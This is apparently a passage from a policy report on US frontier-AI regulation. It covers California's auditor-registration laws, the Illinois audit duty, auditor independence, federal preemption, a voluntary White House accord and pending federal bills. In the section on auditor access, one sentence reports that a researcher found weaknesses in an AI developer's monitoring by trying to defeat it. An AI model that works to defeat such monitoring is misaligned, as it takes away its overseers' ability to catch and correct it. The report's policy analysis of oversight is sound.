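Neither law requires Alder to have an audit. SB 813, whose final text is in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states this expressly. It instead requires the state's Government Operations Agency to decide by 1 January 2028 what an auditor must show to become an "independent verification organization". The criteria must cover technical skill, risk assessment methods, conflicts of interest and independence from the company being assessed. The agency must also create procedures for suspending an organization that misleads the state or has poor cybersecurity. It will consult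 working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, an unregistered person may not sell or conduct covered audits, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Anyone can report misconduct by a registered auditor, and the agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. California-licensed accountants and accounting firms are exempt from some requirements because their own board already oversees them.

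For now, these laws add little to SB 53. Alder can still publish a framework and report on its own tests without ever hiring an auditor. But the laws could make a later audit requirement much easier to pass. In 2025 the Assembly's privacy committee accepted that there were too few qualified auditors. By 2029 California should have a list of qualified auditors and a way to remove bad ones.

SB 813 also gives companies a modest reason to volunteer. If someone sues over harm from an AI model, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. This balance is sensible because a careful auditor can still miss a serious danger. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a rival bill that Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February as SB 3444, would have gone much further. It would protect a developer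 from liability for critical harm if the developer had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Under that rule, Alder would not be liable to the victims if it had carelessly skipped an important test.

### Independence, access and the shortage of auditors

A company that chooses and pays its auditor can also replace it, so an auditor that wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. Illinois prohibits fees that depend on the audit's result, but this does not remove the incentive. Illinois also does not define "financial interest", which clearly covers shares in Alder but may not cover a profitable consulting contract.

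AB 1405 has a broader rule, which prohibits an audit if the auditor has any financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. But lawmakers weakened the rule on jobs. An earlier version barred auditors from working for a company within 12 months of auditing it, while the final law only stops them from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit. An auditor could therefore start work at Alder days after finishing a favourable report on it. A shorter ban would have been better than none, though 12 months might have discouraged good people from becoming auditors in a field with so few specialists.

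The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that supported the California laws, argues in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that reputation will keep auditors honest, as it does in accounting. Its example is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books and collapsed after the fraud came to light. But the risk to its reputation did not make Andersen stop the fraud, so the example also supports the opposite conclusion. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a public board to inspect auditors of listed companies. California's register is a small step in that direction.

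A state could go further by choosing the auditor itself and billing the developer. Illinois and New York already charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws, so the funding method would not be new, but the state would need officials who can judge the quality of auditors.

The auditor's access is a separate problem. The Illinois law entitles the auditor to "materials", which clearly includes documents and test records, but it is less clear whether the auditor may run Alder's model or attack its security systems. METR's David Rein found vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring by trying to defeat it, some of which he could not have found by reading about it. A developer has good reasons to limit such access, since an auditor's laptop holding security details would be a target for spies. The restrictions in the Illinois law address that risk, but an auditor who is not allowed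 to take notes will find it harder to do careful work.

The shortage of skilled people is probably the strongest argument for waiting. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" because there were no objective standards for AI audits, according to a hearing summary by Citizen Portal. She warned that a register without standards would lead to inconsistent audits and distrust. SB 813 partly addresses this by requiring the agency to publish its criteria a year before the register opens, but that deadline does not guarantee that a reliable test for dangerous capabilities will exist by then.

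The number of auditors required is also small, because the Illinois duty applies to each large developer rather than each model. Mondaq cites forecasts of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, but far fewer companies will make them. If ten developers each needed eight specialists for three months a year, the work would equal 20 full-time jobs. Some specialists would still prefer better-paid work with a developer. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year to run an earlier version of the register, far less than the cost of one frontier training run.

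### Attempts to displace state laws

Congress can override, or preempt, state laws. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. In December President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override them. A president cannot repeal SB 53 or any other state law by executive order, and a federal agency can override state law only if Congress has given it the authority.

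Opponents of state regulation, including the Trump administration, want one federal law instead of a patchwork of state laws. A company that sells the same model everywhere may otherwise have to follow fifty sets of rules, and the strictest state could in effect decide for the whole country. This is a serious argument against conflicting rules on how to build a model. It is weaker against the three frontier laws, which have nearly the same definitions, thresholds and documents. Mondaq advises developers that one compliance programme can cover all three. The remaining differences, such as the Illinois audit and New York's 72-hour deadline, add work without contradicting anything in SB 53, so a developer can simply follow the strictest version. (Illinois used the argument for uniform rules itself when it barred its own cities from regulating frontier models.)

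OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, endorsed SB 315 as "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country" and said the three states were beginning to create a "de facto national framework". A large developer has commercial reasons to like this outcome, because it already writes most of the required documents, similar laws reduce its costs, and an audit also binds its competitors. However, Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill* notes that the audit remained contentious among some industry groups.

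New York and Illinois have also prepared for a federal law. Once New York designates a suitable federal rule on incident reports, a developer can follow that rule instead of the state's, as long as it sends New York copies. Illinois would similarly let a developer follow federal rules instead of the state's entire regime, but only if the federal rules include equivalent independent audits. These clauses avoid duplicate work without lowering either state's standards. They would not keep the Illinois audit requirement in force if Congress expressly overrode it.

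### Voluntary testing and the White House accord

The Trump administration's alternative to state laws has so far been a voluntary testing framework for frontier models, created by executive order in 2026. According to Mondaq, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers. This could work better than a fixed compute threshold because the director can consider secret information about what a model can do. But a developer that expects bad results can decline to take part.

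On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on "Super Intelligence". According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, so a company would not break the law by failing to hire the auditor it publicly promised.

State laws could make some of these promises enforceable. If Alder signed the accord and promised in its framework to hire an external auditor, California could fine it for not hiring one. If Alder left the promise out of its framework, California would have to rely on more general laws against misleading the public. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to be audited anyway. The accord therefore matters most before 2028, and for anything its auditors examine beyond compliance with state law.

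### Federal bills on evaluation and suspension

At least one federal bill would make testing compulsory. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) in September 2025. As introduced, it would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before release. A developer that released a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, nearly half of Alder's daily revenue. The bill would not by itself require developers to pass the tests. Unless Congress enacts it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

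The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is closer to the state laws. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, wrote it together. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was revising the bill in November and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when companies use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. This bill will also lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

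Trahan's version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, so Illinois could keep its audit and other states could add stricter rules. A federal law that overrode all state rules on the subject but imposed only a weak disclosure duty could abolish the Illinois audit without replacing it. The choice between these two kinds of preemption may therefore affect safety more than the exact content of the federal disclosure duty.

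Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, published a roadmap in November that calls for mandatory incident reports, liability rules and government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. The European Commission already has the power to halt deployment, but neither SB 53 nor SB 315 gives it to American officials.

In October 2026, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, argued in *Regulating the Frontier* for starting with transparency. That is reasonable when nobody knows which safeguards work, but three states had already done so by then. The disagreement is now more about what should come next, and how soon. A power to suspend models suits uncertainty about safeguards better than licensing every release, because most models could be sold without approval and officials would have to justify each intervention.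 Officials could still make serious mistakes because today's tests are unreliable. A good law would let developers challenge a suspension quickly and require officials to end it if new tests showed that the danger was small.

The November elections improved the prospects of stricter bills but did not guarantee that any would pass. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House if every member votes, and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Some Republicans have shown interest. Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas co-chairs a new AI safety caucus with two Democrats, and Hawley co-wrote the evaluation bill. But the incoming Democratic leaders had not yet agreed even on whether to create a special committee on AI.

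Lau and colleagues suggest that states may move faster than Congress. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and have gained full control of six more state governments. Virginia could be among the first to act, because its legislature, in HB 797, has already ordered a study on licensing AI auditors and may consider a bill early in 2027.
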